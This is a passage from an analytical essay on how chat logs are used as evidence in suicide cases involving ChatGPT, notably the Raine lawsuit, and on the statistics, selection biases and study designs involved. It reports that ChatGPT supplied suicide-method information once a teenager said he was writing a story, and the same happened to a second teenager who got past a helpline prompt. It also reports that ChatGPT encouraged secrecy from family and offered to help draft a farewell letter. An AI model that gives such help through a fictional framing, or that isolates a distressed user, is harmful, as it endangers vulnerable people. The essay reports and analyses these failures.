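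An exchange from March 2025 shows why the totals cannot replace that work. Adam asked about a method of suicide, and ChatGPT answered, adding that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. When he asked a follow-up question, it resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it supplied the information. If OpenAI's lawyers counted those crisis resources among the hundred or more times ChatGPT directed him to seek help, their total includes a direction that came immediately before a serious failure.

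Some replies could support either side. A few days later, ChatGPT told Adam that it was wise not to open up to his mother for now. Soon after, it offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to, or to keep the matter between him and ChatGPT. OpenAI could list that offer as directing him to a trusted person, while the family's lawyers cite it as evidence that ChatGPT was isolating him.

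### What each side quoted

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The excerpts had to be selective, because the lawyers were fitting seven months of conversation into 39 pages. The objection matters only if the missing context would change a reader's judgment.

The family's lawyers quote several messages in which Adam announced that he was about to kill himself, but they summarise ChatGPT's replies as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". Readers cannot tell from this whether the suggestions were perfunctory or persistent. The lawyers also quote a harmful reply from the March exchange, but mention the crisis resources that came before it only in a short note in brackets. They did disclose that ChatGPT had given safer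 replies, but readers have to trust their description of those replies.

A lawyer can also influence readers without leaving anything out. The complaint introduces one exchange with the claim that ChatGPT was feeding Adam's suicidal behaviour through "guidance and encouragement". In the reply that follows, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. Someone who read that reply without the introduction might think it fairly supportive, though they could still reasonably ask why ChatGPT did not urge him to get help at once.

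The family's lawyers concentrated on what the chatbot had written, while OpenAI's lawyers chose excerpts that drew attention to Adam's own statements, including that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT and that people had ignored his cries for help. The news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* notes that journalists could not check these excerpts against the log because OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal.

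Reporters then shorten what the parties give them. PolitiFact printed 39 words of ChatGPT's 384-word reply about Adam's brother. In those words, ChatGPT claimed to know Adam better than his brother did and called itself Adam's friend. A Washington Post headline that December used four of them, "I've seen it all". The other 345 words might include advice to confide in the brother, or something worse than what PolitiFact printed.

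Details can change in the retelling. Orlins, a public defender, wrote an article in *Objection* with the figure 1,275 in its title. Orlins describes the 377 flagged messages as Adam's, although the lawyers, in their paragraph of figures, do not identify who wrote them. Orlins also reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, but readers who see only the title will not learn of that claim.

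Restoring the context does not always help the company. PolitiFact quotes a reply from the day before Adam died, in which ChatGPT told him he did not owe his parents his survival. The complaint quotes more of the reply. ChatGPT also told him that his parents would carry the weight for the rest of their lives, which might have given him a reason to stop. But it then described his wish to leave quietly as love and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

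### Who controls the logs

Adam's parents found his conversations when they searched his devices after he died, so in this case both sides had the text, but the public did not. When OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal in November 2025, it said it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence became public. It also claimed that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Protecting a dead teenager's privacy is a respectable motive, but sealing the transcripts also meant that outsiders could not do the full reading that OpenAI relied on.

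On 17 December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts under seal, and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest. The family's choice is some evidence that they did not fear what a fuller log would show. A request to release everything would have been stronger evidence, since the portion they wanted to withhold might be very private, unhelpful to their case, or both. On 27 December, The Washington Post reported that the full conversations were still not public. A search up to early December 2026 found no later order unsealing them.

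Other plaintiffs have access to less of the record. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025 and complained that the company would not produce his complete logs. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations online, so the estate's lawyers had to start from the ones he had chosen to share. A company that holds the only complete log cannot fairly blame the other side for quoting an incomplete one, unless it has offered to hand over the rest. It may have legal reasons to wait for a court order, but it is then partly responsible for the gaps in the record.

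The newest ruling on secrecy came in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's arguments for sealing the shooter's conversations. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but CityNews reports that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Other plaintiffs can now cite her decision, though other judges need not agree with it. However, Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) describes the documents due on the public record on 8 December as largely unredacted versions of the complaints, so the public would get the passages the plaintiffs picked and not necessarily the full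 log.

The plaintiffs in that case also asked for redactions. The judge granted some but refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor were a central issue in the case.

Courts can also stop a company from choosing which logs the other side sees. In a group of copyright cases, OpenAI had offered news organisations and authors a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company then proposed to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal because the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney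 Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. Unlike the results of a keyword search, a random sample includes conversations that nobody thought to look for. Families could ask for a comparable sample of conversations about suicide, which would include many users who lived. This would raise harder privacy problems than the copyright cases did, because people describe their lives in such conversations and may be recognisable even without their names.

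### The worst reply in a long log

Even an honest lawyer with the complete log will look for the worst reply, and in a long log there is nearly always something to find. Suppose that each reply has a probability *p* of breaking a stated standard and that the replies are independent, so that one bad reply makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single reply is acceptable is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *n* replies are acceptable is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of at least one bad reply is therefore

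1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model breaks the standard once in a thousand replies, a log of 5,000 replies has about a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one that breaks it. Heavy users can reach that number quickly. If half the messages that Bowen Wan's parents counted in one month were replies, she received more than 5,000 that month. Orlins writes that Adam Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred a day in April.

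| Chance that any one reply is bad | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 5,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

In a log of 5,000 replies, a model that gives a bad reply once in a hundred times and one that does so once in a thousand will both almost certainly give at least one. A single bad reply is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote the log. The number of bad replies is more informative, because the worse model would produce about 50 and the better one about 5. Likewise, OpenAI could find a few excellent replies in a log of that length even if the model seldom wrote one.

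Hindsight makes it even easier to find a reply to condemn. As a hypothetical example, a reader who does not know how the case ended might fault one reply in 10,000, but two in 10,000 after learning of the death. In a log of 5,000 replies, this would raise the chance of finding at least one to condemn from 39 to 63 per cent.

### Why bad replies come in clusters

Bad replies in a long conversation tend to come in clusters, so it is a poor assumption that replies are independent. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already accepted that a suicidal user is writing a novel, it is more likely to keep treating his questions as research for fiction. ChatGPT can also carry information from one conversation to the next through its memory feature.

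Clustering can change the result drastically. Suppose the 5,000 replies are divided into 50 conversations of 100 replies each, one conversation in 500 goes wrong, and half the replies in such a conversation are bad. The average is still one bad reply in a thousand, but the chance that the log contains any bad reply falls from 99 per cent to about 10 per cent. The few logs with bad replies would contain 50 or more. On these invented figures, a lawyer who found one terrible reply would probably find many more around it, and a reader who saw only that reply would underestimate how badly the conversation had gone.

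The probability *p* that a reply is bad can also rise as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Suppose that *p* is 0.01 per cent for the first 4,900 replies and 1 per cent for the last 100. The chance of at least one bad reply is then about 78 per cent, but a developer that measured *p* only in short tests would estimate it at 39 per cent.

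*n* should count only the replies in which this particular failure could have occurred. By the family's count, about two thirds of Adam's conversations touched on mental health, so perhaps a third of the log was about other things, such as schoolwork. A reply about geometry had almost no chance of encouraging suicide. Excluding such replies makes *n* smaller and *p* higher than they would be for the whole log.

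The complaint in the Raine case quotes seriously troubling replies from at least eight dates between 21 March and 11 April 2025. The family's lawyers could choose which replies to quote, but OpenAI, which has the whole log, has publicly objected to missing context and has not claimed that the replies were invented. Selection may have made the log look worse than it was, but it cannot explain why the log contains so many such replies within three weeks, and bad luck in a long log is not a convincing explanation by itself.

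### When one reply outweighs a hundred

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, does not accept that ChatGPT's directions to crisis resources make up for the rest of what it said. He told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and that it gave him "a last pep talk". If a chatbot helps a user carry out a suicide plan, its earlier warnings do not make that help acceptable, just as a hundred correctly filled prescriptions do not excuse a pharmacist who then hands over a fatal dose.

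The warnings may also have achieved little. By the seventy-fourth, Adam presumably knew that the hotline existed. If, as OpenAI says in its defence, he had told ChatGPT that the people he trusted were ignoring him, then advising him again to reach out to people he trusted did not address that problem. A better reply might have helped him plan what to say to one of them, or asked what stopped him from calling the hotline. The totals don't show whether ChatGPT ever tried this.

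Still, Adam survived several months of conversations about suicide, and a warning might have helped him through a night during that time. There seems to be no published evidence on how the effect of a hotline message changes when a chatbot repeats it dozens of times to the same person. A count of 74 warnings contradicts a claim that ChatGPT never pointed him to help, but it does not show that the help was adequate.

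Wade-Scott's argument also has a weakness, because people usually identify the critical moment by looking back from the death. In this case, though, a reader could have identified it without knowing that Adam died. By the final night, according to the complaint, he had told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, sent photographs of his injuries and named a date on which he planned to die, so every later reply about suicide came at a critical moment.

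### The rule of completeness

Courts can remedy misleading quotation through the rule of completeness. California's version, which applies to the Raine case, is in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 356*. When one party puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other may inquire into "the whole on the same subject". Either may also introduce any other writing needed to understand that part. In a 2016 decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, the California Supreme Court said the rule is meant to prevent a party from using selected parts to create a misleading impression. A state appeal court held in 2019, in a decision also excerpted by Alexi, that the rule covers only statements with some connection to the part first introduced.

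The bracketed crisis resources in the March exchange would easily qualify under the rule because they come directly before the harmful reply in the same conversation. A hotline warning from February would be more debatable, though it arguably concerns the same subject. Adam's questions about chemistry homework would almost certainly fall outside the rule, even if OpenAI wanted to use them to show jurors that he mostly used ChatGPT for ordinary things.

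The federal courts hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases follow Rule 106. Its current text, in force since December 2023, appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. When one party introduces part of a statement, the other may demand the immediate introduction of any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time", even if that part is hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true.

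The amended rule applies only when a party has created a false impression of a statement and the missing part corrects it, according to the drafting committee's note, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023). A missing part does not qualify merely because it contradicts the quoted one. In the committee's example, a defendant first denies a crime and later confesses. If prosecutors introduce the confession, the rule does not automatically let in the denial.

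Under that standard, a company could not use Rule 106 to introduce every hotline warning from the previous months in response to one harmful reply, because the warnings would not change what the reply meant. It could still offer them separately as evidence, for instance to rebut a claim that the chatbot had encouraged everything the user said. The judge would decide under the ordinary rules of evidence whether jurors should see them.

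The note also distinguishes omitted statements that matter because they are true from those that matter only because someone heard them, which is useful for reading any chat log. Adam's message that people had ignored his cries for help is good evidence of what ChatGPT had to respond to, whether or not he was right. It is weaker evidence that his family ignored him, since he may have been mistaken or too distressed to notice that someone had tried to help.

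Completeness rules apply only to evidence in court. A lawyer can leave the chatbot's better replies out of a complaint, a company can leave the worst ones out of its statement, and a reporter can print 39 words out of 384. Even when the complete log is in evidence, jurors can't absorb thousands of messages equally well. Lawyers will decide which pages to show them and in what order, and jurors will probably remember those pages.

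A full log also leaves out nearly everything that happened outside the chat. Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. The family's lawyers quote the exchange because ChatGPT replied that it, at least, had seen him. The log cannot show whether his mother saw the injury, what she took it to be, or what she would have done if ChatGPT had persuaded him to tell her.

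## How some deaths become known cases and others do not

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, England, died by suicide in May 2025. His parents told the inquest that they had no idea he was struggling. According to Newsbomb's *Βρετανία*, a detective testified that Luca had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods a few hours before his death. ChatGPT was programmed to suggest a helpline, but he got past the warning and it gave him the information. If investigators had not found that conversation, nobody would have connected his death with a chatbot.

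A death has to pass several filters before the public hears of it as a chatbot case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sequence for AI harms in general and warns that the biases at each stage multiply. After a suicide, someone has to open the dead person's device, the chat log has to have survived, and it has to look damning to whoever reads it. Then a lawyer or a reporter has to take up the case.

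### From the device to the newspaper

Adam Raine's parents searched his devices, and the Lebanese police examined Mathias Habib's. Other families may not know the passcode or think to check for chatbot conversations. Relatives have more reason to look if the person's use was conspicuous than if they typed for ten minutes a night. Info.sk's *Muž zomrel po závislosti na chatbote* reports that Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old American, spent up to 12 hours a day with ChatGPT and that people around him noticed he had changed.

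The user may also have deleted the log, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from their families have a reason to do so. Deletion can make a chatbot look better than it was, because a user whom it encouraged to keep secrets may delete its worst replies.

Some logs reach a courtroom without becoming a case against anyone. In August 2025, police found the body of 23-year-old Charlotte Leader in her flat in Bolton, about a year after she had died. AsiaOne's *UK woman found dead in bed 1 year after she died* reports that the only conversations on her phone were with ChatGPT. She had suffered from bulimia from a young age. In her last exchange she asked for help because she had got food again, and ChatGPT told her that she sounded conflicted. Few readers would find that reply shocking, though some might call it feeble. Police found no sign that she had meant to take her life, and the inquest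 ended in an open verdict, meaning the evidence could not establish how she died, according to Antena 3's *Cazul inexplicabil al tinerei de 23 de ani găsite în casă*. Neither outlet mentions a claim against OpenAI.

Lawsuits strongly influence which logs reach the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Of the 45 articles with usable information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Hudon points out that litigation gives journalists a ready-made story, named people and documents to quote. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical records in only one. Four of the 71 articles raised an alternative explanation for what had happened.

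### How the filters raise the share of bad replies

An invented example shows how strongly these filters can skew the set of known cases. Suppose a million users tell a chatbot they are suicidal, 5 per cent of them get a bad reply, and 2,000 of the million die. If the replies have no effect on who dies, 100 of the dead had received a bad reply and 1,900 had not. The table tracks their logs through the filters. The percentages in brackets are the shares that pass each filter, first for logs with a bad reply and then for the rest.

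| Stage | Logs with a bad reply | Logs without one | Share with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user dies | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Someone opens the device (60%, 50%) | 60 | 950 | 6% |
| The log survives and someone reads it (50%, 40%) | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| The log looks damning (90%, 5%) | 27 | 19 | 59% |
| A lawyer or reporter takes it up (67%, 11%) | 18 | 2 | 90% |

A bad reply appears in 90 per cent of the publicised logs of users who died, but only 5 per cent of all users who disclosed suicidal thoughts received one. A reader who has seen only the publicised cases can easily take 90 per cent to be the rate for all such users.

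Working in odds gives the same result. Each filter multiplies the odds that a log contains a bad reply by the ratio of its pass rate for logs with a bad reply to its pass rate for logs without one. The four ratios are 1.2, 1.25, 18 and about 6.3, which multiply to about 171, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:1. Most of the change comes from the last two filters, where people react to what the log contains.

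Now suppose that a bad reply doubles the risk of death. Of those who died, 200 rather than 100 would have received one, and the filters would leave 36 publicised logs with a bad reply and 2 without. The share of publicised logs with a bad reply would rise only from 90 to 95 per cent, so a newspaper reader could hardly tell whether bad replies raise the risk of death.

The share of publicised cases that contain bad replies is nearly as poor a guide to how often the chatbot gives them. If the same filters applied and bad replies had no effect on deaths, they would appear in 63 per cent of publicised cases for a chatbot that gave them to 1 per cent of suicidal users, and in 98 per cent for one that gave them to 20 per cent.

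### The logs that nobody reads

The filters also hide harm. In the example, 82 of the 100 people who died after a bad reply never became known cases. A critic who took the 18 publicised deaths as the total would miss them, along with the 49,900 users who received a bad reply and lived. Known cases can therefore understate how many people a chatbot has failed, even while they exaggerate how often it fails.

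Many deaths probably never become known cases because of where they happen. Mengesha and colleagues put the American share of ChatGPT's users at about 18 per cent, yet 51 of Hudon's 71 articles concerned events in the United States. Hudon's search covered only English and French, which explains part of the gap. American families can also sue in courts that have already let similar claims proceed. The World Health Organization's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 73 per cent of that year's suicides occurred in low- and middle-income countries. If a teenager in one of those countries died after a terrible conversation in Hindi or Portuguese, Hudon's search would almost certainly have missed the death.

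Official causes of death do not reveal a chatbot's possible role. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days* reports that the medical examiner attributed Bowen Wan's death to epilepsy, and that ChatGPT's possible role emerged only because her father read her conversations. If she had deleted them, there might have been no claim to test.

Coroners could find such cases more systematically, because they investigate suspected suicides whether or not anyone sues. At Luca Cella Walker's inquest, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, noted that ChatGPT had shown some concern about why Luca was asking but that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation" (The Guardian, 2026). He said the impact of AI worried him but that he felt unable to act because of its growing scope. The inquest also heard about a culture of bullying at Luca's former school, which was a significant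 factor in his problems.

Coroners in England and Wales can send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to an organisation that could reduce a risk. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (November 2026), the law firm Weightmans wrote that reports raising concerns about AI "seem likely to start appearing". The firm was discussing AI in health care, not consumer chatbots, but its wording suggests that coroners had issued few if any such reports by then.

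### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. WHO's latest global suicide rate is 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, for 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If ChatGPT had no effect and its users died by suicide at that rate, the expected number of deaths would be

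1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year

or about 2,050 a week.

The world rate includes young children, who almost never die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT, and old people, who use it less than the young do. WHO counted 727,000 suicides in 2021, and 56 per cent of them, about 407,000, were of people under 50. Roughly half of the world's 7.9 billion people were then aged 15 to 49. Nearly all of the 407,000 must have been in that age group, so its rate was about 10 per 100,000. If every user were that age, the expected number of suicides among users would rise to about 120,000 a year.

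The expected number of suicides also depends on where users live. WHO's regional rates for 2019 ranged from 6.4 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.2 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *One in every 100 dies by their own hand* (2021). At those rates, 1.2 billion people would have 77,000 and 134,000 suicides a year. The American rate is higher, around 14. If 18 per cent of users are American and the rest die by suicide at the rate of 10 calculated above, the total is about 130,000 a year, or 2,500 a week.

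Estimates of suicides among ChatGPT users can't be adjusted for how users differ from non-users. Some of those at highest risk may be too ill or too poor to use ChatGPT, while lonely people may use it more than others. Some people also have more than one account. A reasonable estimate is that about 2,000 to 2,500 weekly users would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no influence on anyone.

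Many of these users would probably have mentioned suicide to the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still holds, it now amounts to 1.8 million people a week. At the illustrative rate of one death in 3,000 used earlier, about 600 of them would die in a week. Their logs would contain alarming messages shortly before the death, whether or not the chatbot's replies did any harm.

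The calculation does not show that ChatGPT causes no deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by only 1 per cent, it would cause more than 1,000 extra deaths a year. WHO's estimate of suicides worldwide rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021, so nobody would notice an extra thousand in the total. ChatGPT could also prevent as many deaths as it causes, which would leave the total unchanged.

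The calculation also does not show that ChatGPT is to blame for any deaths. People who monitor vaccines compare the deaths observed after vaccination with the number expected by chance. For ChatGPT, only the expected number is available, because nobody has published a count of all the users who died. The few dozen publicised deaths cannot replace that count, because comparing them with the expected 107,000 would absurdly suggest that ChatGPT prevents nearly every suicide among its users.

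### Incident counts

In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues tested whether two public databases of AI incidents could be used to count the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when a user in the United States sought support. They compared 2024 with 2025.

| Method | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
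| Harms those entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit mainly news articles. Its harm count rose sharply in 2025 because of two entries that each covered many people, one of them on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to sort news coverage and groups articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit that reporters return to every few weeks can produce several "incidents" from one death. A writer could accurately report that incidents had tripled, risen sixfold or risen almost tenfold,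 depending on the row of data used.

The monitor even recorded a study as an incident. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their illness. The psychiatrists stressed that the records were not evidence of cause. But the software-written explanation in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who downloads the data and counts the rows will include this entry in the total.

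Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million relevant conversations took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied OpenAI's published shares of undesired replies to get 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad conversations grew by two thirds while their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Someone who saw only the count would think that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though each conversation may have become safer.

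The estimates in the millions are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI measured its shares on conversations it called challenging, and models probably do better in ordinary ones, so the estimates may be far too high. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. If such errors stayed constant, they would largely cancel out when comparing one year with the next. Even so, after allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

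### What the collections of cases contain

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest collection of first-person and family accounts. It analysed 185 reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a death by suicide.

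All four deaths came from the second-hand reports, because the people who died could not report their own cases. Neither four out of 185 nor four out of 90 measures the risk of death, since people found the form because they already believed that a chatbot had caused harm. Someone who had used a chatbot without trouble had no reason to visit the site, and a bereaved parent who had never opened their child's phone would not have known to visit it.

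The form also influenced the results. It included a question for relatives about whether the person had described the AI as conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions. It had no question for relatives about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which appear in 55 per cent of the first-hand reports but only 9 per cent of the second-hand ones. A reader who missed this omission could conclude that chatbots mostly harm people who had been well.

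Morrin and colleagues had two clinicians rate each report and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.00 for whether the person had died by suicide but only 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm. The clinicians worked from short, unverified accounts written afterwards. The form for relatives did not include a request for the chat log, so the researchers could not check what the chatbot had written.

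Two of the researchers receive funding from OpenAI for other work, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author. These interests could bias the paper in different directions. Morrin and colleagues cautiously describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and do not claim to establish prevalence or cause.

Other collections recruited their cases differently, and the share of deaths varies enormously between them.

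| Collection | How cases got in | Size | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrin and colleagues | People chose to fill in a support group's form | 185 reports | 4 by suicide (2%) |
| Press tally cited by Info.sk | Journalists looked for mental health crises linked to ChatGPT | Nearly 50 people | 3 (about 6%) |
| Hudon | News searches that included the word "suicide" | 61 articles with a coded outcome | 35 by suicide (57%) |

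Hudon's percentage is based on articles, not people, so one death can count five times if five newspapers covered it. Where the outcome was known, 19 of 21 articles about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 articles about adults. A teenager who became ill and recovered was apparently much less likely to make the news.

Researchers sometimes choose a narrow source on purpose. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Difficulty with self-control was the most common concern, which is unsurprising in a sample drawn partly from an addiction forum. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 reported cases, three for each of six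 kinds of harm, including suicide, to write test conversations. The cases don't need to be representative for that purpose, but because each kind of harm was given the same number of cases, suicide's one-sixth share doesn't show how common it is.

### What a case series can show

Doctors call a collection of cases like these a case series. Drug regulators depend on case series because a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000. When several doctors independently report the same unusual illness after the same drug, regulators treat the reports as a signal, which is a reason to investigate and sometimes to warn patients before the investigation ends.

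A case series, or even a single case, can also suggest how harm happens. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one patient. The doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several factors that affected his behaviour and his engagement with treatment, not as the main cause of his illness. One patient is enough to show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion and to give researchers something specific to look for. Similarly, a chat log that contains encouragement to die proves that the model can produce it.

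A case series cannot give a rate because it leaves out users who had similar conversations and came to no harm, as well as people who died without using a chatbot. The number of reports also depends on publicity. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, so the cluster may reflect a real rise in harm. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August 2025, when recent events were easiest to remember. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, attributes part of the rise in hospital notes about chatbots to greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. He also fears that the problem is more common than most people think.

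A handful of cases is sometimes nearly enough to identify a cause. In 1971, doctors in Boston compared eight young women who had a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurred at their age with 32 similar women who did not have it. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Eight cases could settle the matter because the cancer was extremely rare and few of the patients' mothers would have taken the drug if it were unrelated to the cancer. Suicide and ChatGPT use, however, are both common, so many users will die by suicide even if ChatGPT played no part.

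### The study that would estimate the risk

The Boston doctors' comparison was a case-control study, and researchers could use the same design for chatbots. They would take every suicide in a region over a set period from coroners' records, whether or not it had made the news. They would match each person who died with someone of the same age and sex who had also told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and was still alive on the date of the death. They would then obtain chat logs covering the same number of weeks for both people, and reviewers who did not know who had died would mark the bad replies.

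Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers find a bad reply in 50 of 500 logs from people who died and in 25 of 500 from people who lived. The odds of having received a bad reply are 50 to 450 in the first group and 25 to 475 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.5. Because death is rare whether or not someone received a bad reply, this would mean that people who received one were roughly twice as likely to die.

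It would not yet mean that the reply was the reason. People in deeper trouble send more messages about suicide, which gives the chatbot more chances to fail. Researchers would therefore also have to match people on how many such messages they had sent and how severe their condition was before the first bad reply. Matching on severity *after* that reply would be a mistake, because the reply might have made the person worse, and matching would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

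The choice of controls also determines which question the study answers. Comparing users who died with living users who disclosed similar thoughts would show whether bad replies are associated with death. To find out whether using a chatbot is itself associated with death, researchers would need controls from the general population, including people who never use one.

The main obstacle for researchers is access to logs. Families can hand over the logs of people who died, but researchers also need logs from living people, who would have to consent to strangers reading some of their most private messages. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would reintroduce selection bias. A company could avoid part of the problem by matching its own accounts against death records and publishing only totals, though outsiders would need a way to check its work.

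No published study seems to have compared chat logs in this way. The Danish search comes closest to a health-record study, and it did not start from people who complained about chatbots. The researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings, and found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Of the 38 patients with possible harm, six had problems involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Dividing 38 by the 54,000 patients whose notes were searched gives 0.07 per cent, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots and the researchers could not tell from the notes how the patients would have fared without chatbots.

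Surveys cover the general population but measure depression instead of suicide. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in all 50 American states for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Among those aged 45 to 64, daily users of AI had 50 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked Increased Depressive Symptoms*. AI use may make people depressed, or depressed people may use AI more.

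Perlis and other researchers then analysed surveys that had followed people over time, using methods designed to imitate a randomised trial. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that they found no evidence that regular use causes depressive symptoms. They suggested that the earlier association may have come from other differences between users and non-users, but they could not rule out substantial effects in a very small group of people. Any deaths that chatbots cause would fall in such a group, and people who have died cannot answer a follow-up survey.

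## Conversations that helped, and why they are hard to count

A user's death has a known date, often leaves a chat log, and sometimes leads the family to sue. When a chatbot helps someone through a suicidal night, there is no such event to investigate, so no coroner holds an inquest, the police have no reason to search the phone, and no relative calls a lawyer. Even the person who was in danger cannot be sure that they would otherwise have died by suicide.

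Most of the evidence that chatbots prevent suicides comes from users who describe their own experience. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, gathered several accounts in *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). One is an essay by an anonymous software engineer who had decided to end her life and showed ChatGPT her farewell note. ChatGPT argued against her reasons, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. She had confided in nobody else, and she credits ChatGPT with saving her life. If she had died, a lawyer might have quoted the same exchange and asked why ChatGPT was debating her farewell note when she needed a person with her.

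### Thirty students who used Replika

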